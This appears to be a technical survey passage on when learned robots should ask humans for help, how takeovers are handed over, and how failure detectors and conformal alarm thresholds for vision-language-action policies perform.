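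The cut-off for "plausible" comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to set a threshold. The threshold keeps the rate at which the robot leaves out the right option below a chosen limit $\varepsilon$, if new cases resemble the past ones. To set it, the researchers collect $N$ past cases with known right answers and give each a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, called $\hat{q}$. The robot then keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least $1-\hat{q}$.

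With 400 past cases and an acceptable error rate of 15%, the 341st score sets the cut-off. Suppose that cut-off is a confidence of 0.2. If the model's confidence is 0.45 for the plastic bowl, 0.35 for the metal bowl and below 0.2 for everything else, the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had asked for the plastic bowl and the model's confidence in it were 0.9, the robot would go ahead. For tasks with several steps, the researchers score each past task by the step where the model was least confident in the right option, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

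The method guarantees that the robot will do the right thing in at least 85% of new cases. The actual procedure uses a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky sample of past cases. The remaining 15% can include cases where only a wrong option passes the cut-off and the robot acts on it without asking. Ren and colleagues report needing 10 to 24% less human help than competing methods. A later system, *CoFineLLM* (2025), retrains the language model so that it needs to ask less often.

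KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can physically carry out whichever step the person picks, which is often false for a learned policy. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) therefore checks what the policy would do. The system draws several possible movement sequences from the policy, and a learned simulator predicts where each would lead. Another model describes each outcome in words, such as the block ending up in the back right hole. The system then compares these descriptions with the instruction, using a conformal cut-off similar to KnowNo's, and includes "none of the above" as an option.

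If one outcome remains plausible, the robot carries out that movement. If several remain, it asks a question, such as whether the person wants the block on the left or the right, so the person doesn't have to steer when a short answer is enough. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy probably can't do the task, and the robot asks the person to take over. Yuan and colleagues report a 30% improvement in ambiguous cases over earlier systems without a calibrated cut-off. The method still depends on the simulator, and if the simulator wrongly predicts that a clumsy grasp will hold, the robot may go ahead without asking.

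### The handover

A request for a takeover often reaches someone who is busy with something else, so each one costs time beyond the steering itself. Hoque and colleagues write the total burden on the person as

$$B = C \cdot (L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per run, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average length of a takeover. In the ring task, an older method called SafeDAgger requested 3.9 takeovers per run and used about 20 steps of human control in all. ThriftyDAgger requested 0.9 and used about 44 steps. These figures imply that ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden whenever a switch costs more than about eight steps. It almost certainly does for someone who has to put down other work and find out what has gone wrong.

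Stopping the robot gives the person time to do this. In the three-robot study, robots that needed help waited until the person was free. A moving vehicle may only be able to slow down, which gives the person less time but avoids an abrupt stop.

The person's controls must also match the robot's pose. If the position of a hand controller sets the position of the gripper, and the person's hand is 30 cm to the left of the gripper when they take over, the gripper will lunge 30 cm. Ingelhag and colleagues avoid this by sending the velocity of the hand instead of its position, so the gripper stays still when the hand does. However, when an operator in their set-up is recording ordinary demonstrations, letting go of the trigger pauses the arm so that they can reposition their hand. During a takeover, letting go returns control to the policy, so an operator who did so out of habit would restart the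 policy.

When a robot requests help without explaining why, the person has to work out the cause. KnowNo turns the remaining options into a plain-language question, which also shows the person what the robot is unsure about. Li and colleagues' two rules could also help, since a sudden drop in progress may point to a fallen object and a long stall may point to an obstacle or a missed grasp.

A person cannot always fix a failure by steering the robot. In one task in *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a robot pours a cup of marbles into a bowl and may tip the cup over instead. The system computes a failure score by comparing the run so far with the demonstrations. After an alarm, it moves the arm back to where it was when the score was last at or below a fifth of its current value, while a person puts the marbles back in the cup, so the next attempt starts from a familiar scene. This requires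 someone in the room, so a remote operator could not do it alone.

If the robot gets control back too early, the person has to take over again. ThriftyDAgger returns control only when the policy's proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the estimated risk is below the median for past states. With a 1% budget, the robot requests help only when the risk is above the 99th percentile, so the risk must be much lower for it to resume control than to keep it. This gap stops control from switching back and forth, just as a thermostat avoids constant switching by turning the heating on and off at different temperatures.

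People handed control back sooner when they could choose when to do it. In the ring task, takeovers lasted about 50 steps under ThriftyDAgger's rule and about 14 when the person decided. The longer takeovers also gave ThriftyDAgger more than twice the share of human-controlled steps to learn from, which may explain part of its higher success rate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the person finishes the run, which avoids a bad handover but takes more of the person's time.

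### When nobody answers

ARMADA puts requests for help in a queue and assigns the oldest to the next free operator. If all the operators are busy or the connection fails, a robot that can't continue on its own needs a default state to enter, called the safe stop. For road vehicles, engineers call it the "minimal risk condition".

When an arm has dropped a block on a table, stopping only delays the task, but in other situations stopping can do harm. An arm that freezes while pouring boiling water keeps pouring. If stopping cuts the power, the gripper may drop its load or the arm may sag onto someone. A car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash behind it. Designers therefore have to define a safe stop for each stage of a task, such as setting the jug upright, lowering the load or pulling off the road. These manoeuvres need working perception and control, either of which may have failed.

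### Remote assistance and remote driving

Companies disagree about whether a remote operator should drive a robotaxi that has stopped in a bad place to get it moving again. Remote driving gives the operator direct control of the car's motion, whereas in remote assistance the operator answers queries from the car or advises it while the car keeps control of its motion.

According to the news site Futurism, a Waymo spokesperson said around the time of a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company's remote assistance operators never drive the cars. They make higher-level decisions, such as where a stuck car should go next. Tesla also tries other kinds of intervention first, but its policy director told Senator Ed Markey in a letter that operators may temporarily drive the car as a "final escalation maneuver". They can do so only at up to 10 miles per hour. The director wrote that remote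 driving lets Tesla promptly move a car that "may be in a compromising position".

With remote assistance, the car still senses and brakes for itself, so it can stop for a cyclist whom the remote adviser can't see. Late advice is also less dangerous than late steering. But if the car has misidentified a plastic bag as a solid obstacle, advice to drive on may not help, because the car still has to act on what it perceives. Remote driving avoids this problem by relying on the person's perception instead, but it depends on a video link, which adds a delay. The speed limit of 10 miles per hour reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a car at that speed travels about 4.5 metres every second.

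A person could give the PR2 robot both kinds of help in a household task. If the robot couldn't find the drink, the person could mark it on the camera image and let the robot grasp it. If the grasp failed, the person could steer the arm. This order seems sensible for other robots too, since the person takes over only the part of the task that the robot can't do.

### How interventions become training data

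Takeovers record the corrections that ordinary demonstrations mostly lack. To test how much these corrections help, Ingelhag and colleagues trained five policies on different mixtures of full demonstrations and takeovers, then measured how much rice each policy moved in 45 seconds, averaged over ten trials.

| Training data | Rice moved |
|---|---|
| 20 full demonstrations | 4.0 g |
| 40 full demonstrations | 19.8 g |
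| 20 full demonstrations and 20 takeovers | 35.4 g |
| 60 full demonstrations | 41.0 g |
| 20 full demonstrations and 40 takeovers | 49.2 g |

With 40 recordings in total, the mixture with takeovers was clearly better. With 60, the difference was small enough to be chance, given how much the trials varied. But takeovers are shorter, so the last policy needed only 466 seconds of recordings, compared with 869 seconds for the 60 full demonstrations.

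Sirius also learns from the timing of interventions. If a person steps in, the robot was probably doing something wrong just beforehand. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the recorded steps into four classes: original demonstrations, normal robot operation, interventions, and the moments just before an intervention. They train the policy with a weighted form of behavioural cloning:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

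Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $w$ is the weight for the class of that step. Interventions get a high weight, and the steps just before them get a low one so that the policy does not learn to repeat its mistakes. The robots keep working while a new policy trains on everything collected so far. The method improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% on two simulated tasks and 27% on two real-robot tasks.

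ARMADA builds on this approach and adds automatic requests for help and the rewinding step. Yu and colleagues compared it with Sirius on four real tasks, including hanging a mug and folding a towel. Each task began with 50 demonstrations, followed by three rounds of operation with retraining in between. ARMADA raised the average success rate by 25.9%, more than four times the gain with Sirius. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Part of that gap arises because rewinding required more interventions at first, so the rate had further to fall. People also restored the scene by hand when using ARMADA. The gains were much smaller without rewinding.

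Retraining does not always help. Li and colleagues tested policies on four real tasks, with 20 runs per task. Before retraining, the policy succeeded in 39 of 80 runs. After two rounds of retraining, it succeeded in 51 with their own method of requesting takeovers, but only 42 with ThriftyDAgger's. On a block-stacking task, ThriftyDAgger's policy went from 13 successes out of 20 to 14 and then 11. These changes are small enough to be chance, but they give no assurance that an update improves the robot at every task.

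Past intervention rates are therefore a poor guide to an updated robot. They were measured on a policy that has since been replaced, and the failures that remain may be of a different kind. After retraining with ARMADA, for example, many of the remaining failures came from misjudging a mug's orientation or the depth of the gripper's hold, and further corrections may not fix these errors.

Liu and colleagues point out that people also start intervening at different points as they get used to a new policy. The robot's rule for requesting help may change too. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot that learns when to request help and requests it less often as its actions approach the expert's. ThriftyDAgger resets its thresholds to keep to the chosen budget, so its request rate could stay near 1% per trigger even if the policy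 improved greatly.

Markey asked Tesla how often its operators take over, but the company declined to say, on the grounds that the answer would reveal trade secrets. A number would have been of little use for judging the cars' current reliability without the software version it came from and the rule for calling an operator.

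## How does a detector notice that a learned robot is going wrong?

Several of the robots described above request help when a score crosses a threshold. Engineers have computed such scores from camera images, the policy's proposed actions, the activations in its neural network, the progress of the task, and predictions of what the next actions will do. If a block slips out of the gripper, some scores may rise at once, others several seconds later, and others not at all.

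To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes. If each run is given the highest score it reached, the AUC is the probability that a random failing run has a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

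For a detector with a fixed threshold, they often report the balanced accuracy instead:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\text{detection rate} + 1 - \text{false-alarm rate}\big)$$

The stalled-gripper detector from the first section has a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, which gives it a balanced accuracy of about 90%. None of these three measures shows how late the alarms came.

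### Unfamiliar inputs

A neural network can turn a camera image into a long list of numbers, called features, in such a way that similar scenes get similar numbers. A simple detector stores the features from past successful runs. While the robot works, the detector measures how far the current features are from the nearest stored ones, and it raises an alarm if the distance grows too large. This needs no examples of failure. If some are available, the detector can store those too and use the difference between the two distances:

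$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{success}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{failure}})$$

Here $e_t$ is the current features and each $E$ is a stored set. The score is high when the scene looks unlike past successes and similar to past failures.

FAIL-Detect (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network trained on successful runs instead of a store of examples. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that two of FAIL-Detect's scores did best. One, random network distillation, trains a network to copy the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed, on features from successful runs. The copy is good for familiar inputs and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the gap between the two outputs measures novelty. The other score, logpZO, is a learned density. A network learns to transform the features of successful runs into a bell curve, and inputs that land far out in the tails count as unlikely.

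All these detectors have trouble with new tasks, where everything looks unfamiliar whether or not the robot is succeeding. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a common distance measure on OpenVLA, an earlier version of the policy in the *RESCUE* study, in ten simulated household tasks. The measure's balanced accuracy was 67.0% on tasks it had trained on and 51.3% on held-out tasks, barely better than guessing. The learned density score also did worse on tasks it had not trained on, where its AUC fell from 90.4% to 63.4% in simulated tests in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

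The detector can also miss failures in familiar scenes. If a block slips a centimetre in the gripper, the image differs from one of a successful run by only a few pixels, so the distance may hardly change.

### Inconsistent actions

When a policy starts from random numbers, a detector can sample ten action chunks for the same image and measure how much they vary, for instance by adding up the variance of each number in the chunk. Wide variation may mean that the policy is uncertain about what to do. ThriftyDAgger's novelty trigger made a similar comparison between several copies of a policy.

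However, the variance can be large even when every plan is safe, for example if half of the chunks pass a box on the left and half on the right. Sampling also takes time. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten chunks instead of one took 1.5 times as long with $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, and 2.2 times as long with a variant called $\pi_0$-FAST.

Agia and others developed Sentinel, a monitor that compares successive plans. Suppose a policy plans 16 actions, carries out eight and then plans again. The last eight actions of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same moments, so the two plans should roughly agree if nothing unexpected has happened. Sentinel samples many plans each time and computes a statistical distance between the old set and the new one. Comparing whole sets reduces the problem with the box, because both sets contain the same mixture of left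 and right until the robot commits to a side. The original version drew 256 samples, which is practical for a small policy but not for a large VLA.

This comparison, called STAC, is meant to catch erratic behaviour. A robot that reaches steadily for the wrong shelf produces plans that agree with one another, so its score stays low. Some runs in *RESETTLE* failed this way, with consistent actions. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

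STAC's performance varies widely between policies. In Gu and colleagues' simulated tests on held-out tasks, it had the highest AUC of any method with $\pi_0$-FAST, at 85.3%, but only 47.9% with $\pi_0$, slightly worse than guessing. They used ten samples instead of 256, which may have lowered its scores. STAC can't monitor the original OpenVLA because that policy plans one action at a time, so successive plans don't overlap.

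FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines a score for the novelty of the robot's observations with a score for the uncertainty of its actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the two scores separately in simulation. On held-out tasks, the novelty score's AUC fell from 87% to 66%, while the action score's rose from 79% to 84%. Uncertain actions seem to be a better sign of trouble on a new task than unfamiliar images.

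The combined detector can be accurate but slow to raise an alarm. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested FIPER on simulated runs of OpenVLA. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, the best of the methods compared, but its alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failing run, counting a missed failure as 100%.

### The policy's internal features

A VLA computes thousands of numbers, called features, as it turns an image into an action. Gu and colleagues took the features from the last layer of $\pi_0$-FAST, just before the model converts them into movements, and projected those from many simulated runs onto a two-dimensional map. Features from failing runs clustered in one region, even when the runs came from different tasks. In one example, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

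SAFE is a small neural network that learns to recognise this region. To train it, the researchers let the policy attempt a set of tasks, saved the features at each step and labelled each run as a success or a failure. Nobody had to mark the moment when a run went wrong. At every step, the better version of SAFE gives the current features a value between 0 and 1, and its score is the running total:

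$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $g$ to make the following loss as small as possible, where $y_i$ is 1 if run $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t \big(t - s_{i,t}\big) + (1-y_i) \sum_t s_{i,t} \Big]$$

The loss is lowest when every step adds almost 1 to the total in a failing run and almost nothing in a successful one.

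The score is the running total of the trained network's outputs. If the network outputs 0.1 per step while a run is going well and 0.9 per step after the robot drops something at step 20, the score is 2 at the drop and 11 ten steps later, compared with 3 if the run had kept going well. An alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold that changes over time and is set by conformal prediction from successful runs. Because the total can never go down, the points added when a robot fumbles remain until the end of the run, even if it recovers. An alternative version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, and its score can fall again.

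Gu and colleagues mainly tested whether SAFE works on tasks it has never trained on. They ran OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST on ten simulated tasks, trained the detector on seven and tested it on the other three. They also ran a reproduction of $\pi_0$ on two other simulated robots with four tasks each, holding out one task per robot. They repeated everything with three random choices of held-out tasks and compared SAFE with 17 other scores.

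On the held-out tasks, the best version of SAFE had an average AUC of 78.0%, compared with 73.9% for the best detector based on distances. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a failing run a higher failure score than a successful run. Both detectors used the same internal features and labelled runs, so the classifier added about four points.

Most of that lead comes from one of the four settings.

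| Policy and simulator | SAFE | Best distance method |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.5% | 69.5% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | 80.4% | 84.6% |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO | 73.3% | 70.3% |
| $\pi_0$ reproduction, SimplerEnv | 84.8% | 71.3% |
| Average | 78.0% | 73.9% |

The two detectors averaged almost the same, 81.4% and 81.3%, on tasks they had both trained on. The internal features are clearly informative, but there is weaker evidence that a classifier uses them much better than a simple distance measure does.

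Gu and colleagues also tested SAFE on a real Franka arm on 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. The running-total version again had the highest AUC of the methods they tried. In the examples they show, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper, so a person watching would also have seen those failures.

SAFE adds less than a millisecond of computation per step, because the policy has already computed the features. Its main drawback is the amount of data it needs. The real-robot test required 390 failed runs, and failures are tolerable when a robot handles blocks and bowls but not when it handles glassware or works near people. The engineer also needs access to the policy's internals, which a company that sells a robot may not provide.

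### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the grasp is labeled a failure too. Park and colleagues argue that these wrong labels make the detector worse. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, is meant to find the steps where a run goes wrong without anyone marking them.

The method trains on pairs of runs. The highest score in the failing run must exceed the highest score in the successful run by a margin $m$, and the detector pays a penalty if it doesn't:

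$$\max\Big(0,\; m - \max_t s_t^{\text{fail}} + \max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big)$$

With a margin of 0.5 and peaks of 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.2. This penalty depends only on the peaks, so the detector can still give the good grasp a low score. Another penalty splits a failing run at the step where its score rises most sharply, and requires the average score to be higher after that step than before it. Together, the two penalties encourage a score that stays low until something goes wrong and then stays high.

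Park and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, and on a real xArm 6 robot with $\pi_{0.5}$. On held-out simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy was 83% with OpenVLA and 89% with $\pi_0$, compared with 78% and 80% for SAFE. On the real arm, it reached 91% on held-out cube tasks and 97% on held-out kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. SAFE was slightly better on the cube tasks that both had trained on, at 99% to 97%. When the researchers changed only the labels in their system, marking every step of a failing run as bad, balanced accuracy in simulation with OpenVLA fell by 19 points. This supports their explanation of why SAFE is less accurate on held-out tasks.

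A detector can also be trained with more detailed labels. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, which trains on the part of each run just before the failure. The paper reports up to 30% more early detections than the best learned alternative at the same false-alarm rate. This approach requires someone to identify where each failure began. The accompanying data set contains 3,180 annotated runs.

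### Task progress

A person supervising a robot would probably look at whether the task was getting done. Vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, can attempt the same judgement. The monitor in *Recova* (2026), a system for automatic recovery, gives such a model the first and latest images from four cameras, two recent snapshots taken a second apart and the model's own last three verdicts. The model then judges whether the robot needs an intervention. This approach requires no training on the robot's own failures and can in principle catch a robot whose actions are steady but wrong.

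Vision-language models can be too slow to monitor a robot as it moves. Park and colleagues tested an open one with eight billion parameters as a monitor for OpenVLA in simulation. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement, long enough for an arm running at twenty actions a second to carry out about 47 actions. Hide-and-Seek took a millisecond. The vision-language model also had a lower balanced accuracy, at 71% compared with 84% for Hide-and-Seek.

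The accuracy comparison somewhat disadvantaged the vision-language model, because a single negative judgement anywhere in a run counted as an alarm. If a model had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting failure at each judgement, it would raise a false alarm in about 40% of runs with 50 judgements. Requiring two negative judgements in a row might have helped. A larger model might also have made fewer mistakes, though it would probably have run more slowly.

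Progress Probes, the method of Bhardwaj and colleagues, get an estimate of progress from inside the policy instead. They take successful demonstrations and label each step with the share of the run still to go, $\zeta_t = 1 - t/T$, where $T$ is the length of that demonstration. They then fit a linear function that predicts this share from the policy's internal features. During a run, the detector compares the prediction $\hat\zeta_t$ with the share that should remain if the robot were keeping to the average pace:

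$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 200 steps, half the task should remain at step 100. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3, and the robot is well behind schedule. A robot that keeps missing a block falls further behind with every attempt.

The probe needs no failed runs for training and takes 0.026 milliseconds to run. In simulation, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested it on 600 runs of $\pi_{0.5}$, half of them failures, across six tasks. Its AUC was 90.9%, compared with 93.0% for SAFE, which was also trained on 300 failed runs. On held-out tasks the two were about equal, with the probe at 90.0% and SAFE at 89.6%.

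The same study measured how early each detector caught the failures, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%. Robometer, in the last row, is a four-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video. The study used a version with extra training on the same tasks.

| Share of failures caught by | 25% of the run | 50% | 75% | The end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
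| SAFE, running total | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, recurrent | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Halfway through the run, even the best detector had caught only 37% of the failures. Some delay is unavoidable, since a run that fails at the last step gives little to detect before then. But a detector can have an AUC above 90% and still raise alarms too late for many uses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that alarms often arrive once intervention can no longer save the run.

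The hardware results are harder to interpret. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a Franka arm on six tasks, with 20 runs each. They scored the detectors on whole runs and on individual moments before and after a failure, but their task-by-task figures cover only individual moments. By that measure, the probe's average AUC on held-out tasks was 81%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's density score and 60% for SAFE. When the probe had trained on all six tasks, they report averages of 78% for the probe and 69% for FAIL-Detect, but their figures for the individual tasks average 72% for the probe and 76% for FAIL-Detect.

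Results from such small tests can be unstable. On pouring coffee beans, the probe's AUC was 26% after training on the task, far worse than guessing, and 84% when the task was held out. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the policy's features barely change when a few beans spill, because the spill covers a small part of the image and the arm's movements look normal. A probe that measures progress would have trouble with any failure where the robot stays on schedule but does the job badly. It could also raise false alarms when a robot is slow but succeeding.

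### Predicted consequences

Most of these detectors judge the current situation. If the gripper is about to knock over a glass, the current image may still look fine. A detector that predicts the effect of the next action chunk could raise the alarm before the robot moves.

Liu and colleagues' ReAP system works in two stages. First, a network learns to estimate the risk of failure from camera images. In a failing run, the target for this estimate rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, so early images that still look normal get a low value. Then a second network takes the current image features and the chunk of actions that the policy proposes, and predicts what the features will be after the robot carries out those actions. The first network estimates the risk of failure from these predicted features. The system raises an alarm if either the current risk or the predicted risk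 exceeds its threshold.

To check that the predictor relied on the proposed actions, the researchers gave it actions from a different run of the same task. Its balanced accuracy in simulation with OpenVLA fell from 76% to 67%. When they trained the predictor with the actions set to zero, its accuracy fell to 60%.

They tested the full system on four combinations of policy and simulator, with eight to ten tasks each. The average balanced accuracy was 80%, and the average alarm came 41% of the way through a failing run. With OpenVLA, FIPER's balanced accuracy was four points higher than ReAP's, but its average alarm came at 81% of the run, compared with 33% for ReAP. For an overseer who needs time to reach the controls, the earlier alarm would often be worth the loss of accuracy.

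Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a real robot, where its balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy needed for each chunk. The robot didn't act on the alarms, which allowed a fair comparison with other detectors on the same recordings. The test therefore doesn't show whether acting on the alarms would have prevented any failures.

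*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction to much longer tasks, where a single image is often ambiguous. A cup on the table is normal before a grasp, but after the robot has tried to lift it, the same image means that the grasp failed. Foresight uses a world model, a network trained on video that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes certain actions. The detector receives the whole sequence of predictions so far and computes the probability that the run will fail. Training it requires runs labelled as successes or failures. It needs only the camera images and the policy's proposed actions, so it could monitor a robot whose maker keeps the policy's internals secret.

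The hardest test used simulated household tasks in which successful runs averaged 8,557 steps. Foresight's AUC was 76%, compared with 72% for the best alternative. Its lead in balanced accuracy was larger, at 78% to 64%, but Zhang and colleagues report each method at whichever threshold setting scored best in testing, whereas an operator would have to choose the setting in advance. On real robots, Foresight's AUC was 87% to 93% in three of the four combinations of robot and policy. A version that assessed each moment without the history scored 50% to 59% on the real robots, which supports the argument about ambiguous images.

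### Delayed and frozen cameras

All the image-based detectors depend on the images being current. If a camera freezes on a picture of an untouched table, the scene looks familiar and the policy may continue confidently with a task that has already gone wrong.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the camera images against the robot's own motion. The arm's joint sensors and recent commands show where the gripper should appear in the next image and how it should have moved. If the joints have moved but the image hasn't changed, or the image shows the gripper where it was a moment ago, the system infers that the camera feed is frozen or delayed. This check requires no training because it uses the arm's known geometry.

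When the images are late, the system shifts them to match the arm's current position, checks the actions the policy then proposes, and may slow the arm or shorten the action chunk. When the images are frozen, the system cannot correct them, so it stops the arm.

Yu and colleagues tested this with $\pi_0$ on 40 simulated tasks, with 50 runs of each task under each condition. Images that lagged three frames behind reduced the policy's success rate from 92.6% to 76.2%, and ActFovea raised it to 86.0%. With frozen images, the unprotected policy completed only 3% of its 2,000 runs. ActFovea stopped the arm safely in all 2,000 and completed none, including the few that would have succeeded by luck. The arm made an average of two more small movements after ActFovea detected the freeze, compared with about 259 without the stopping rule.

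It matters whether images are late or frozen, as a simpler safeguard shows. It paused the robot whenever the images were too old and waited for fresh ones. With a constant delay, no image was ever fresh enough, and the success rate fell to zero.

The paper reports no false-alarm rate, but the success rate on undisturbed runs was 93.2% with the safeguard and 92.6% without it, so any false alarms can't have spoiled many runs. The paper includes no tests on a real robot, where blurred images, poor calibration and irregular delays would make the comparison harder. ActFovea also addresses only a narrow set of faults. If a block falls out of the gripper in front of a working camera, the image still matches the motion, so another detector would have to detect the drop.

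### How much depends on the task

Several later papers use SAFE and FAIL-Detect's density score as baselines, which gives some idea of how well the results for these two methods carry over. The table below gives balanced accuracies on real robots. The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues and the last two from Park and colleagues. All the policies were versions of $\pi_{0.5}$.

| Task | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | The paper's own detector |
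|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 69% | 65% | 71% |
| Stacking plates | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| Picking up cubes | 68% | 63% | 80% |
| Held-out cube tasks | 80% | 66% | 91% |
| Held-out kitchen tasks | 88% | 84% | 97% |

SAFE's accuracy varies by 21 points from task to task, which is more than the gap between SAFE and the newer detector in any row. An engineer therefore has to test a detector on a particular robot's own tasks to know how well it will work there. In every row, the newest detector scores highest in a comparison from its own paper, though on the cubes it ties with FIPER. These papers compare ReAP, Foresight, Hide-and-Seek and Progress Probes with older detectors but not with one another, so it isn't clear which of the four is best.

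### What the operator sees

Most of these detectors produce a single number. Someone can use it to find the robot that needs attention, but not to work out whether the problem is a dropped block, a jammed drawer or a frozen camera.

Some signals suggest why the robot is going wrong. A high Progress Probe score means the robot is behind schedule, and ActFovea classifies the fault as a delay, a freeze or a visual obstruction to choose its response. VLA-TuG predicts the kind of failure. On held-out tasks, Bhatt and colleagues report that the correct kind was among its top three guesses up to 44% more often than with a method that always guesses the most common kinds. An operator could use the three guesses as a checklist.

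A vision-language model can write a sentence explaining its verdict. Recova's monitor produces a recovery instruction along with its verdict, but this goes to the robot's control software. An operator could read it too, though a fluent explanation from a model that misjudges many runs could send them looking for the wrong problem.

A short video clip would let operators judge for themselves. Hide-and-Seek could help choose the clip, since Park and colleagues found that its score rose most sharply close to the moment when human-readable signs of failure began. Software could replay the few seconds around that moment next to the live picture. Park, Gu, Bhardwaj and their colleagues all evaluated their detectors by scoring runs but didn't measure how operators responded, so we can't tell from their results whether a clip, a sentence or a number would lead to the quickest correct decision.

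## When is an alarm worth acting on?

An alarm is worth acting on when the expected benefit outweighs what is lost by acting. Stopping a robot that was about to succeed wastes a good run, while stopping one that has already failed only saves time. Alarms from the same detector can be worth acting on for one robot but not for another.

### Setting the threshold

Many failure detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses to decide when to ask a question. In the simplest version, which *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses, the engineer collects calibration runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that 90% of these peaks lie below it.

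The small correction used in KnowNo turns this into a guarantee. The engineer takes $N$ successful runs not used to train the detector, sorts their peaks in ascending order, and sets the threshold at the peak in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 runs and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is the 95th peak.

If the next successful run happens under the same conditions as those 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds whatever the detector measures and however its scores are distributed. The limit covers the whole run, not just a single step, because the method uses each run's highest score. Agia proves such a bound for STAC, the score that compares successive plans.

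A 5% limit requires at least 19 successful runs, a 1% limit at least 99, and a 0.1% limit at least 999. With only 18 successful runs and a 5% limit, the formula points to the 19th peak, which doesn't exist. In such a case, CheckVLA, a monitor for household robots (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), treats the threshold as infinite, so the alarm never sounds.

A constant threshold can be wasteful, because some stages of a task produce high scores even when all is well. The gripper touching an object, for instance, changes the camera image abruptly. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, the paper on FAIL-Detect, therefore let the threshold vary over the run. CheckVLA does the same with

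$$\delta_t = \mu_t + \hat{q}\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and spread of the score at step $t$ in successful runs, and $\hat{q}$ comes from applying the ranking procedure to each run's largest deviation from that average. In simulation, this threshold gave 4.8% false alarms, compared with 7.1% for a constant threshold that Liu and colleagues tuned by hand. It also caught more failures in time.

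### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so it gives no information about the share of failures the detector will catch. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy the same 5% limit and catch about 5% of failures.

An engineer who worries more about missed failures can calibrate on dangerous situations instead. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a driver warning system and a robotic grasping task. To keep the share of missed dangers below $\varepsilon$, the method needs as few as $1/\varepsilon$ examples, or 20 for a limit of 5%. The false-alarm rate has no guaranteed limit, although it was low in the paper's tests.

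Even for false alarms, the limit holds only on average over the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports that many detectors calibrated on a single data set exceeded their target. With 99 runs and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate will usually lie between about 3% and 7%, and can occasionally reach 10%. Some papers also skip the small-sample correction, including *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which treats its limit as approximate.

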